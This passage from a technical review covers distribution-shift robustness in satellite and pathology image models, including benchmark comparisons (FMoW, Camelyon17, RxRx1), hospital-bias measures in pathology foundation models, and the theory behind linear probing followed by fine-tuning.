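SkyScript's coverage is also uneven, because its free high-resolution images come mostly from the United States and Europe, and OpenStreetMap is less complete in developing countries. SkyCLIP should therefore improve least in the kinds of places where FMoW models do worst. Wang and colleagues report only a single FMoW accuracy, with no separate scores for later years or for regions, so their results can't show whether this happens.

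### What a training set of 200 million examples adds

Google's RS-SigLIP2MR, from November 2026, has far more training data than these models. Hachnochi and colleagues started from SigLIP2, a general image-text model, and trained it on more than 200 million examples. One part of the data is overhead images with captions that the language model Gemini wrote from nearby Google Maps landmarks. A second part is overhead images from the web with their original text. A third covers nearly all the world's land, with more images of cities and farmland than of empty areas. They then added close-up crops of objects such as boats, bridges and oil wells.

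They compared it with SigLIP2 and with RS-SigLIP2, an earlier Google model trained on older versions of the three main parts. Besides the usual classification tests, they gave the models a search task. A model ranks about a million images of the United States by similarity to a query such as "car parked on grass", and scores higher when the matching images come first.

| Model | FMoW, zero-shot accuracy | RESISC45, zero-shot accuracy | Search score |
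|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 41.3 | 72.4 | 50.7 |
| RS-SigLIP2 | 48.1 | 80.1 | 42.1 |
| RS-SigLIP2MR | 50.6 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

SigLIP2, which has no special training on satellite images, scores 13 points higher on FMoW than the best SkyCLIP model. It scores about 15 points higher than the original CLIP, and training on satellite data then adds about 9 more. Better general pretraining has therefore helped at least as much as specialization, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from different papers and SigLIP2 is also a larger model.

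RS-SigLIP2 classifies scenes better than SigLIP2 but does worse on the search task. Training on captions that describe whole scenes probably made it less sensitive to small objects, and the crops in the newer training set seem to have corrected this. A specialized model's FMoW score is therefore a poor predictor of how well the model will find a particular object.

Even RS-SigLIP2MR misclassifies about half of the FMoW images. Fine-tuned CLIP reaches 73.3% on the in-distribution (ID) test set, so the images contain information that zero-shot classification misses, or at least the labels follow patterns that a model can learn.

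Like Wang and colleagues, Hachnochi and colleagues report only overall accuracy for FMoW, so the worst region could have gained much more or much less than 9 points. Their search tests don't measure that gain either. The nine smaller image sets in which they checked every image show places in the United States, Europe, India and Japan, but none in Africa.

### Tests that contain no shift

Most other comparisons of remote-sensing models use datasets that are not split by year or region. In *Exploring the Potential of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training for Multi-Source Remote Sensing Data* (2026), OmniRSCLIP, a model that also handles radar and other sensors, reaches 85.2% accuracy on the aerial scene dataset AID, compared with 66.4% for CLIP of the same size. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure robustness to new years or places.

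Scores on these collections also vary widely from paper to paper. RemoteCLIP ViT-L/14 scores 88.5% on AID in the same comparison, but 70.9% in Wang and colleagues' paper. Neither figure is a fair zero-shot score, because RemoteCLIP's training data includes images from AID, as Hachnochi and colleagues point out. SkyCLIP ViT-L/14 scores 68.5% on EuroSAT in *Beyond Templates* (2026), about 15 points more than any version of SkyCLIP in Wang and colleagues' table. The most likely reason is different prompts, since *Beyond Templates* is a study of how to word them.

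Zero-shot scores don't reliably predict which model will learn best from a few labels either. *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared four models on ten datasets. GeoRSCLIP and SkyCLIP had similar average zero-shot accuracy, but GeoRSCLIP did better with every method of training on a few labelled images. This favours GeoRSCLIP when labels are few, but it doesn't show how the model would do on FMoW's later images, and Hachnochi and colleagues' table has no FMoW score for it.

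### Models trained on images alone

Other satellite models learn without captions. Some learn by comparing several images of the same place, and others by filling in hidden parts of an image. Neither method teaches the model to match images to class names, so these models have no zero-shot score and need labelled images before they can classify.

SatMAE (2022) learns by filling in hidden patches of images. Its pretraining data include FMoW's training images, without their labels, and its developers tested it on FMoW's ordinary validation set. That set covers the same range of years as the training set, so the result measures accuracy without a shift in time. Rerunning the test on the WILDS split wouldn't fully solve this, because the original FMoW training set extends into the years that WILDS reserves for testing, and SatMAE has probably learned from unlabelled images of that period.

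DINOv3 also has a satellite version, which Meta pretrained on 493 million unlabeled satellite images. Meta tested it on tasks such as estimating tree height and mapping land cover, but not on the WILDS split of FMoW. Fine-tuning the satellite and web versions on the same WILDS training images and scoring each region separately would show whether satellite pretraining helps with later images of Africa or only raises accuracy where it is already high.

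## CLIP, BiomedCLIP and pathology models on tissue and cell images

Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 does no better than chance at detecting tumours in Camelyon17. Chi and colleagues measured 50.1% accuracy on a test set where half the patches contain tumour. The larger ViT-L/14 reached 64.2%, below the 70.3% of the first WILDS baseline, which was trained on labelled patches without pretraining.

The zero-shot failure comes mostly from the text, not the image features. In the same comparison, an earlier method that uses only CLIP's frozen ViT-B/16 features reached 93.2% at the test hospital, after training on labelled patches from other hospitals and adapting to a few unlabelled ones from the test hospital. The features must therefore separate tumour from healthy tissue fairly well.

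With only two classes, the zero-shot rule is very simple. The model answers "tumour" when

$$
u(x)\cdot(w_{\text{tumour}} - w_{\text{normal}}) > 0 .
$$

The cut-off is fixed at zero for all images. If stained tissue generally matches one prompt slightly better than the other, every patch gets the same label. Accuracy is then 50%, even if tumour patches consistently score higher than healthy ones. A hospital's stain could also shift all the scores in the same way. This may be what happens with ViT-B/16, but accuracy can't confirm it. The area under the ROC curve could, because it measures how often a tumour patch scores higher than a healthy one and doesn't depend on the cut-off.

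### The effect of prompt wording

Some changes to prompt wording have little effect on accuracy. *LiT* (2021), which trained a text encoder to match a frozen image encoder, lists three sets of prompts for Camelyon patches, including "healthy lymph node tissue" versus "a lymph node tumor", with changes in accuracy of 0.8 to 1.9 points.

*BiomedXPro* (Silva, Eashwara and colleagues, 2025) started from BiomedCLIP, an image-text model trained on figures from research articles. BiomedCLIP's zero-shot macro F1 on Camelyon17 was 41.9. On a balanced two-class test, random guessing scores about 50 and always giving the same answer scores 33, so BiomedCLIP either strongly favoured one class or got more patches wrong than right.

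Silva and colleagues left both encoders frozen and searched for better text. A language model wrote 50 pairs of descriptions, each pairing one of healthy tissue with one of tumour. The researchers scored each pair on a few labelled patches, gave the language model some of the better pairs, and prompted it for new ones, repeating this for 500 rounds. The final classifier takes a weighted vote among the best pairs. With four labelled patches per class, macro F1 at the unseen hospital rose to 90.2. One simple pair, "No increase in mitotic activity" and "Increased mitotic activity", scored 0.92 by itself on the images used in the search.

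Using labels to choose the phrases means this is no longer zero-shot classification, because someone without labels couldn't tell which phrases work. The phrases' success also doesn't show that BiomedCLIP understands them. When the search had one labelled patch per class, a top-scoring pair contrasted no plasma cells with many, but plasma cells are immune cells and not a sign of metastatic breast cancer. Such a pair may work only because it improves the cut-off between the two classes. Silva and colleagues compared the winning phrases with known visual signs for skin lesions and blood cells, but not for Camelyon17.

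*PathLang* (2026) changes the diagnostic wording given to pathology image-text models while keeping the slides the same, and it also finds the models fragile to these changes. Its Camelyon17 plots show the text vectors separated from most slide vectors. Contrastive models generally have this gap, so it isn't evidence of poor understanding.

### BiomedCLIP

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built the training data for *BiomedCLIP* from 15.3 million captioned figures in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The figures range from X-rays and tissue slides to bar charts. About half have several panels, so one caption often describes several different pictures.

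These captions are longer than typical web captions and contain many terms that CLIP's vocabulary splits into fragments. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the text encoder with PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. They also raised the maximum caption length from 77 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for 90% of the captions. When the model had to match each figure in a validation set to its caption, the new encoder raised the share of correct first choices from 64.5% to 69.0%, and the longer limit raised it further, to 73.5%.

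The training data made a much larger difference. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 found the right caption 11.8% of the time before further training on the same figures and 81.6% afterward, with its original text encoder. The complete BiomedCLIP design reached 82.9%.

Zhang and colleagues compared image inputs 224 and 384 pixels wide and kept 224. The larger size improved caption matching by 1.7 points, but it nearly doubled training time and lowered zero-shot scores on all five classification tests. On one of them, PatchCamelyon (PCam), a set of 327,680 lymph-node patches from the older Camelyon16 slides, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.2%. PCam patches are only 96 pixels wide, so enlarging them further adds no detail and may add noise.

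BiomedCLIP's score of 73.4% without labels is far above chance and hard to reconcile with the macro F1 of 41.9 that Silva and colleagues measured for it on Camelyon17. The two tests used different patch collections and measures, and possibly different prompts, so the results don't show whether the model does poorly on images from a particular hospital or with particular prompt wording.

### PLIP, CONCH and the THUNDER leaderboard

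Other image-text models specialise in pathology. PLIP was trained on about 208,000 pathology images and their descriptions from medical Twitter. CONCH was trained on more than 1.17 million image-caption pairs, according to the review *The Augmented Cytopathologist*. QuiltNet, from *Quilt-1M* (2023), is OpenAI's CLIP fine-tuned on a million pathology images paired with text.

Zhang and colleagues found that PLIP did poorly on PCam, and suspected this was because people seldom post images of lymph-node metastases on social media. *Boosting Vision-Language Models for Histopathology Classification* (2024) attributes much of the difference between its zero-shot scores and those in the original papers to prompt templates, and its own templates improved PLIP's results considerably. CONCH had the highest average accuracy of the models compared in that paper.

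In October 2025, MICS Lab added a zero-shot leaderboard to *THUNDER*, a benchmark for models that classify patches of tissue. The leaderboard covers 16 datasets, and its "wilds" column presumably shows results on Camelyon17, the only dataset of tissue slides in WILDS. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100. KEEP and MUSK are two other pathology image-text models.

| Model | "wilds" | PCam | Average of 16 datasets |
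|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 89.4 | 71.4 | 52.4 |
| CONCH | 83.2 | 57.8 | 46.6 |
| MUSK | 71.2 | 53.5 | 47.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.2 | 55.6 | 27.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 56.8 | 48.1 | 18.7 |
| PLIP | 51.0 | 46.1 | 34.7 |
| QuiltNet | 44.3 | 65.8 | 33.4 |

KEEP reaches an F1 score close to 90 with no labelled patches, well above the 70.3% accuracy of the first trained baseline. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but they are usually close when classes are balanced. On this dataset, specialised pretraining can therefore replace much of what labels provide. Neither BioCLIP on iWildCam-like photographs nor the satellite models on FMoW came close to doing this.

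Pathology data alone doesn't guarantee this. General CLIP ViT-L/14 beats both PLIP and QuiltNet in the "wilds" column, although it trails them on average across the 16 datasets. The first two columns both measure whether a model can tell if a lymph-node patch contains tumour, so their scores differ more than they should. CONCH scores 25 points lower on PCam than on "wilds", and QuiltNet scores 21 points higher. A badly placed cut-off would produce differences this large. KEEP leads in both columns, so its advantage is probably real, but the order of the models below it is weak evidence of which has better features.

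### How strongly features encode the hospital

Many of the largest pathology models learn from images alone. UNI, Virchow and their successors are pretrained on patches from huge collections of slides, mostly with DINOv2 or similar methods, and a user then trains a classifier on their features. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that this kind of pretraining captures any difference between images, including technical ones. Training on slides from many hospitals therefore may not teach a model to ignore differences in stain and scanner.

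De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a way to measure this. Take a patch $i$ with biological class $y_i$ (here, the cancer type) from medical centre $c_i$, and find the $k$ patches whose feature vectors are closest to its own. Let $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ be the class and centre of the $j$-th neighbour. The *robustness index* is

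$$
R_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_{ij}=y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_{ij}=c_i)},
$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If patches typically have 30 neighbours of their own cancer type and 40 from their own centre, the index is 0.75. A value below 1 means that the centre shapes the neighbourhoods more than the cancer type does. Neighbours that share both count in the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1, so small differences in the index can hide larger differences in the features.

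With $k=50$ and 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres, Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI 0.88, and UNI2-h and the first Virchow 0.93. Virchow2, at 1.2, was the only one of ten models to score above 1. A linear classifier on UNI's features identified the centre 95.6% of the time but the cancer type only 71.3%. For Phikon-v2, the figures were 99.3% and 83.0%.

Kömen and colleagues extended this work into *PathoROB*, a benchmark with four datasets, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Linear classifiers identified the hospital from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. PathoROB's version of the robustness index runs from 0 to 1, so its values cannot be compared with the earlier ones. The 20 models tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and models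 with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69).

Models that also train on text were among the most robust. Captions usually describe the disease and seldom the scanner, so training a model to match images to captions may lead it to keep less technical detail. If so, image-text pretraining would help even users who never write a prompt.

One of PathoROB's datasets uses slides from Camelyon16 and Camelyon17. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on this dataset before and after training them further to ignore differences in scanning and staining. The table shows results for six of the ten.

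| Model | Average index, three PathoROB datasets | Index on Camelyon | Index on Camelyon after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.862 | 0.926 |

For nine of the ten original models, Camelyon gave the lowest index of the three datasets. Scanner differences seem to be a large part of the reason. Three of the five Dutch hospitals used the same scanner model, and their patches formed a single cluster in Phikon-v2's feature space. The other two hospitals each had a different scanner, and each formed its own cluster. Automatic clustering of the features recovered the hospitals moderately well, but the clusters had no relation to whether a patch contained tumour. After the further training,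 which used no slides from these five hospitals, the clusters followed tumour status instead of hospital.

Filiot and colleagues are testing their own method, and most of them work at Waiv, a company that develops such models. Still, the further training improved the index for all ten models without reducing accuracy overall on three other benchmarks. But a model can be accurate without a high index, since the original UNI2-h had the best linear-probe score in their tests despite an index of only 0.544 on Camelyon.

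Other 2026 studies broadly agree that the hospital signal is widespread. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites findings that features encode the hospital and scanner more prominently than the biology. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models with a different measure and got similar rankings on three benchmarks, so the differences between models don't depend on one collection of slides. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its model is the most robust yet. Aignostics, the company behind the model, also helped create PathoROB, so a comparison by an outside group would be more convincing.

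*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* varied the stain and scanner in controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours and found that UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust to these changes, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the PathoROB results, because features can encode which hospital a slide came from without the classifier relying on that information. Whether the classifier relies on it depends largely on the labelled training data.

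### Errors when hospital and diagnosis are correlated

Suppose that 90% of the training patches from hospital A contain tumour, but only 10% of those from hospital B do, perhaps because A is a cancer centre. A classifier that looked only at the hospital would be right 90% of the time. A linear head can easily predict the hospital from the features, so training will give that signal some weight, and it will affect predictions most where the tissue is ambiguous. The classifier will then be biased towards calling a tumour patch from B normal. An ID test set with the same imbalance would hide the problem, because the shortcut still works there.

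BIFOLD describes one such case, in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. Pretraining on more slides does not necessarily fix this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argued that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with misleading patterns in the labelled data, and here the pretrained features make the misleading pattern easy to find.

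Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested how the problem grows by building training sets with increasingly strong links between hospital and diagnosis. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the hospital determines the diagnosis. With equal numbers of patches from A and B, the example above has a V of 0.8. Their classifiers combine the features of many patches into one prediction for a whole slide. The hospital signal still affected these predictions, although combining patches could have averaged it out. The size of the effect depended on both the pretrained model and the method of combining patches.

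Some errors occur even without such a correlation. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours and examined the mistakes for two cancer types that each had images from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. Nearest-neighbour classification is an especially severe test because it uses the features unchanged, whereas a trained head can learn to give the hospital signal little weight.

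Kömen and colleagues tested two corrections after pretraining, standardising the images' colours and removing differences between hospitals from the features. Each reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Carretero and colleagues found no consistent benefit from ComBat, a statistical method for removing hospital differences. If diagnosis and hospital are strongly linked, removing these differences can also remove some of the difference between tumour and healthy tissue. Collecting images of both tumour and healthy tissue from every hospital, where possible, avoids this problem.

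Camelyon17 in WILDS measures accuracy at one unfamiliar hospital, so a good score on it doesn't rule out shortcuts of this kind.

### Why RxRx1 has no zero-shot version

RxRx1 can't usefully be turned into a task of matching images to words. Its 1,139 classes are genetic treatments, most of them short pieces of RNA that reduce the activity of a particular gene. The gene's name identifies the treatment but doesn't describe how the treated cells look. One can describe a tumour as having "large, irregular nuclei", but no such description exists for most of these treatments, and many of their effects are too subtle for a person to put into words. DataComp excludes RxRx1 from its zero-shot tests.

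BiomedCLIP's training captions mention many genes, but the images paired with them include charts, gels and tissue sections as well as cells, and seldom show the same stains and treatments as the benchmark. A gene name also doesn't identify the full effect of an RNA treatment, since the RNA can disturb other genes too.

The images do contain a lot of information about the treatment. The first WILDS baseline, which learned from labelled images without any text, identified the correct treatment for 29.9% of images from new experimental runs, compared with 0.09% for random guessing.

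Microscopy models therefore either train directly on treatment labels or pretrain on cell images alone, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Researchers then average the feature vectors for each treatment and compare the averages. Treatments that disable genes with related functions should produce similar cells and so similar vectors. Researchers can check this against databases of known gene interactions. For drugs, some models match images to chemical structures instead of captions.

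The experimental run leaves its mark on these features much as the hospital does on tissue features. Microscopy has a convenient correction, because each run usually includes control cells that received a standard treatment or none. If $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of a feature among the controls in run $r$, one replaces the feature's value $z$ with

$$
z' = \frac{z-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}.
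$$

This expresses each cell image as a difference from the controls in the same run and needs no labels for the treatments under study. It can't remove every effect of the run, since a change in temperature, for example, may alter treated and untreated cells differently. Hospitals have no equally simple reference, because their healthy and diseased samples come from different patients and often from different parts of the body.

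## Linear probing followed by fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning usually gives higher ID accuracy than linear probing, and researchers long used it by default for OOD work too. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing ID (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate OOD (59.3% against 66.2%).

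*LP-FT* (linear probing, then fine-tuning) first trains the head on frozen features, then trains the probed head and the encoder together. It averaged 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD, about 1 point and 10 points above full fine-tuning. Probing takes little compute, so LP-FT needs about as much in total as full fine-tuning. Some practitioners already used this recipe as a rule of thumb before it was proposed as a way to improve robustness.

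The shifts vary greatly in size. CIFAR-10.1 is a new set of photographs, collected in almost the same way as CIFAR-10. In DomainNet, the models train on sketches and are tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Living-17 and Entity-30 keep the same classes but use different subclasses for training and testing. For example, the bears in the training set are black bears and sloth bears, while those in the test set are brown bears and polar bears.

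| Training set and OOD test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL (similar photographs from another source) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
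| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

The remaining four shifts use ImageNet as the training data. Three of the ten tests, all using CLIP encoders, account for almost 90% of the gap between probing and fine-tuning: DomainNet, ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers get them wrong). On the other seven, probing was ahead by only about a point on average.

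LP-FT's advantage over full fine-tuning reflects greater effective robustness, not just higher ID accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues compared versions of the two models that both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT reached 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning reached 81.8%.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear model, $f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$. The matrix $B$ is the encoder, which turns $d$ inputs into $k$ features, and $v$ is the head. With training inputs as the rows of $X$ and their targets in $Y$, the squared loss has the gradient

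$$
\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X .
$$

Like the weights in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' logistic regression, the encoder does not change in directions perpendicular to the training inputs, so the features $Bu$ stay the same if $Xu = 0$. Features along the directions in the training data do change, and the same head has to work for both kinds of features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change *feature distortion*.

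A small example has two inputs and one feature. The true answer is $x_1 + x_2$, so the correct weights are $(1, 1)$. Pretraining has produced $B = (0.707, 0.707)$, which points in the right direction and only needs scaling. All the training data lie on the first axis, where an input of 1 has the target 1, and the head starts at 0.

Linear probing keeps $B$ fixed and needs $0.707\,v = 1$, so $v = 1.414$. The resulting weights, $vB$, are $(1, 1)$. The model's predictions are also correct along the second axis, which was absent from the training data.

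Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $B_1$ together, while $B_2$ stays at 0.707. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), they follow

$$
\frac{dv}{dt} = -2\,(vB_1 - 1)\,B_1, \qquad \frac{dB_1}{dt} = -2\,(vB_1 - 1)\,v .
$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $B_1$ makes the right-hand sides equal, so $v^2$ and $B_1^2$ grow at the same rate and $v^2 - B_1^2$ stays at its starting value of $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. Training stops when $vB_1 = 1$, and the only positive values that meet both conditions are $B_1 = 1.13$ and $v = 0.88$. The weight on the second input is then $0.88 \times 0.707 = 0.62$.

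The fine-tuned model has weights of about $(1, 0.62)$. It fits the training data perfectly but gives answers 38% too low on the second axis. The encoder grew along the first axis, so the head stopped growing before it reached 1.414. Stopping early would not help, because $v$ rises steadily from 0 to 0.88, so the second weight is never above 0.62.

LP-FT trains the head before fine-tuning because a better starting head reduces the damage. If $v$ starts at 1 instead of 0, the second weight ends at 0.80. If $v$ starts at the probed value of 1.414, the training error is already zero, so both gradients are zero and the weights don't change.

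### The theorem and its conditions

The general theorem gives a minimum for the OOD error of full fine-tuning at every moment of training:

$$
\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{OOD}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).
$$

Here $w_\star$ is the correct set of weights, and $\varphi$ measures how badly the starting head is aligned with the ideal head $v_\star$, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2|$. The other terms set the conditions under which the theorem applies:

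- **Good pretrained features.** $\epsilon$ is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones. If it is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem says nothing.
- **A large shift.** $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$ for OOD inputs. It is above zero only if those inputs vary in every direction, including directions missing from the training data.
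- **Features that respond to the missing directions.** $\theta$ is the largest angle between the space the features use and the space of missing directions. A right angle would make the bound useless, but random data almost never produce one.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the OOD error of probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On ID data, fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct slightly wrong features, which probing leaves unchanged.

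The theory is less complete for LP-FT. The proof that LP-FT avoids distortion assumes perfect features, in which case linear probing alone already has no error. The claim that LP-FT outperforms both linear probing and fine-tuning therefore depends on experiments.

### Tests on real networks

One test of the theory is to measure how far each image's feature vector moves during training. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167, while LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. This large reduction under LP-FT is good evidence for the theory. The difference between ID and OOD images is weaker evidence. In the linear model, features in unseen directions don't move at all, but full fine-tuning moved the OOD features almost 90% as far as the ID ones, evidently because real OOD images have a lot in common with the training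 images. On FMoW, full fine-tuning moved the OOD features slightly further than the ID ones, contrary to the theory's prediction.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether full fine-tuning did worse only because it ran for too long. They chose each method's settings, including when to stop fine-tuning, by OOD accuracy, which gave each method an unrealistic advantage. The average for full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% for linear probing.

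Fine-tuning should outperform linear probing when the theorem's conditions fail, and Kumar and colleagues found that it did. On CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is tiny, fine-tuning beat probing by almost 10 points. To test weaker features on Living-17, they replaced the MoCo-v2 encoder, which was pretrained on unlabeled images, with an older version that is about 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then reached 71% OOD accuracy and probing 66%, whereas probing had been ahead with MoCo-v2.

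*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) found a similar pattern among fine-tuned models on ImageNet-A. In a model with especially poor OOD accuracy, fine-tuning had changed the deep features substantially, and moving them partway back to their pretrained values improved accuracy. In stronger models, the features had stayed close to those values, and the same correction helped less. The detailed comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't show how general the pattern is.

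### CLIP on iWildCam and FMoW

The results differ for CLIP on the WILDS datasets. Goyal and colleagues ran all three methods with CLIP ViT-B/16. The ImageNet OOD score is an average over five test sets.

| Method | ImageNet, ID | ImageNet, OOD | iWildCam, ID macro F1 | iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | FMoW, ID accuracy | FMoW, OOD worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
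| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |

On ImageNet, the results match the theory, with linear probing beating full fine-tuning out of distribution and LP-FT beating both. On the WILDS datasets, linear probing is the worst method on every measure, both in and out of distribution.

On WILDS, too, LP-FT is little better than full fine-tuning. The OOD scores on iWildCam are nearly equal. On FMoW, LP-FT scores 1.2 points higher, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (40.4 ± 1.0 and 39.2 ± 0.7). Its clearest gain is 1.6 points on iWildCam photographs from cameras seen in training.

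The most likely explanation is that CLIP's features are too weak in these domains for the theorem to apply, especially on FMoW, where linear probing is much less accurate than fine-tuning even on in-distribution images. Preserving weak features is less useful, and changing them can improve accuracy on out-of-distribution images too.

Goyal and colleagues' baseline is also stronger than the one in the theory because it starts from the zero-shot head, which should already prevent some distortion. The starting head seems to matter on ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues started standard fine-tuning from a random head and found that probing beat it by an average of 10 points over four ImageNet shifts. With the same CLIP model, Goyal and colleagues found a gap of 2.4 points over those four shifts and a fifth. Other training settings also differed, so the head may not fully explain the smaller gap.

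The text-derived head can't be the main reason for the WILDS results, though. A probed head is far more accurate on both datasets, yet starting fine-tuning from it barely improves OOD performance.

### A different FMoW test

In Kumar and colleagues' FMoW experiment, linear probing scored 36.6% OOD, compared with 32.0% for full fine-tuning and 36.8% for LP-FT. However, they trained on about 20,000 images from North America and tested on Africa and Europe, whereas the standard WILDS split trains on all regions and tests on later years. They also used an encoder pretrained on unlabelled FMoW images, so its features suited satellite images much better than CLIP's do.

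They chose that encoder deliberately, and noted that fine-tuning might do better with one pretrained on ImageNet. Goyal and colleagues' results with CLIP are consistent with this. The two experiments suggest that whether probing or fine-tuning works better on satellite images depends heavily on the encoder, although the different splits could also matter.

Even with the satellite encoder, the evidence on FMoW is mixed. LP-FT scored 51.8% ID, well below full fine-tuning's 56.5%. Full fine-tuning's OOD score was also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of ±3.5 points. When Kumar and colleagues chose the settings by OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning rose to 40.2% and overtook probing's 37.1%. FMoW was the only one of the ten shifts where this changed which method won. This result contradicts the prediction that a fine-tuned model never catches up with probing during training.

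### When the pretrained model lacks a feature

The original theory assumes that pretraining has already found nearly all the useful features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies the case where one is missing. In its model, the correct output is a sum of $m+1$ features. Pretraining has found $m$ of them, and fine-tuning must learn the remaining one without spoiling the others.

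When the pretrained encoder lacks a feature the task needs, LP-FT only delays the distortion. During probing, the head can't use the missing feature, so its weights on the old features shift to compensate. Those weights become wrong once the encoder starts to learn the missing feature during fine-tuning. The head then has to readjust, and because the encoder is training at the same rate, the old features change too.

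Boursier and Flammarion simulated this with 20 known features, one new feature and 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well at first, but its test error later rose, and it ended with about as much feature distortion as full fine-tuning. Two alternatives did better but took longer: training the head much faster than the encoder, and using L2-SP, a penalty on the distance between the encoder's parameters and their pretrained values.

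They also proved that the first alternative can work with little data. In the limit where the head adjusts instantly, the number of examples needed to learn the new feature grows with the number of inputs $d$, but not with the number of features already known. Learning everything from scratch would take at least on the order of $m \times d$ examples. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, features at right angles to one another, and $d$ much larger than $m^2$.

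CLIP on iWildCam or FMoW is closer to this situation than to the one in the original theory, but the new theory's remedies haven't helped much there. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, L2-SP scored 35.3 OOD on iWildCam and 39.4% on FMoW, no more than 0.3 points above full fine-tuning on either. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues tried both remedies, including a head that learned ten times faster than the encoder. Each raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to about 80%, but LP-FT reached 82.6%. The simulation also draws its test data from the same distribution as its training data, so it doesn't directly predict performance under a shift.

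Penalising changes in features may work better than penalising changes in parameters, at least on satellite images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports that a simple feature penalty raised worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 40.2% to 42.8%, but lowered OOD macro F1 on iWildCam from 35.6 to 34.7. Some of the changes that full fine-tuning makes to CLIP's features on FMoW therefore seem harmful, even though the features clearly need to change.

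### The size of the head

Probing also makes the head larger, which gives LP-FT a second way to protect features. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, approximated fine-tuning by a single small step from the starting parameters. The features $g(x)$ of an image or text $x$ then change by

$$
\Delta g(x) = \eta \sum_{i} K(x, x_i)\, W_0\, \delta_i ,
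$$

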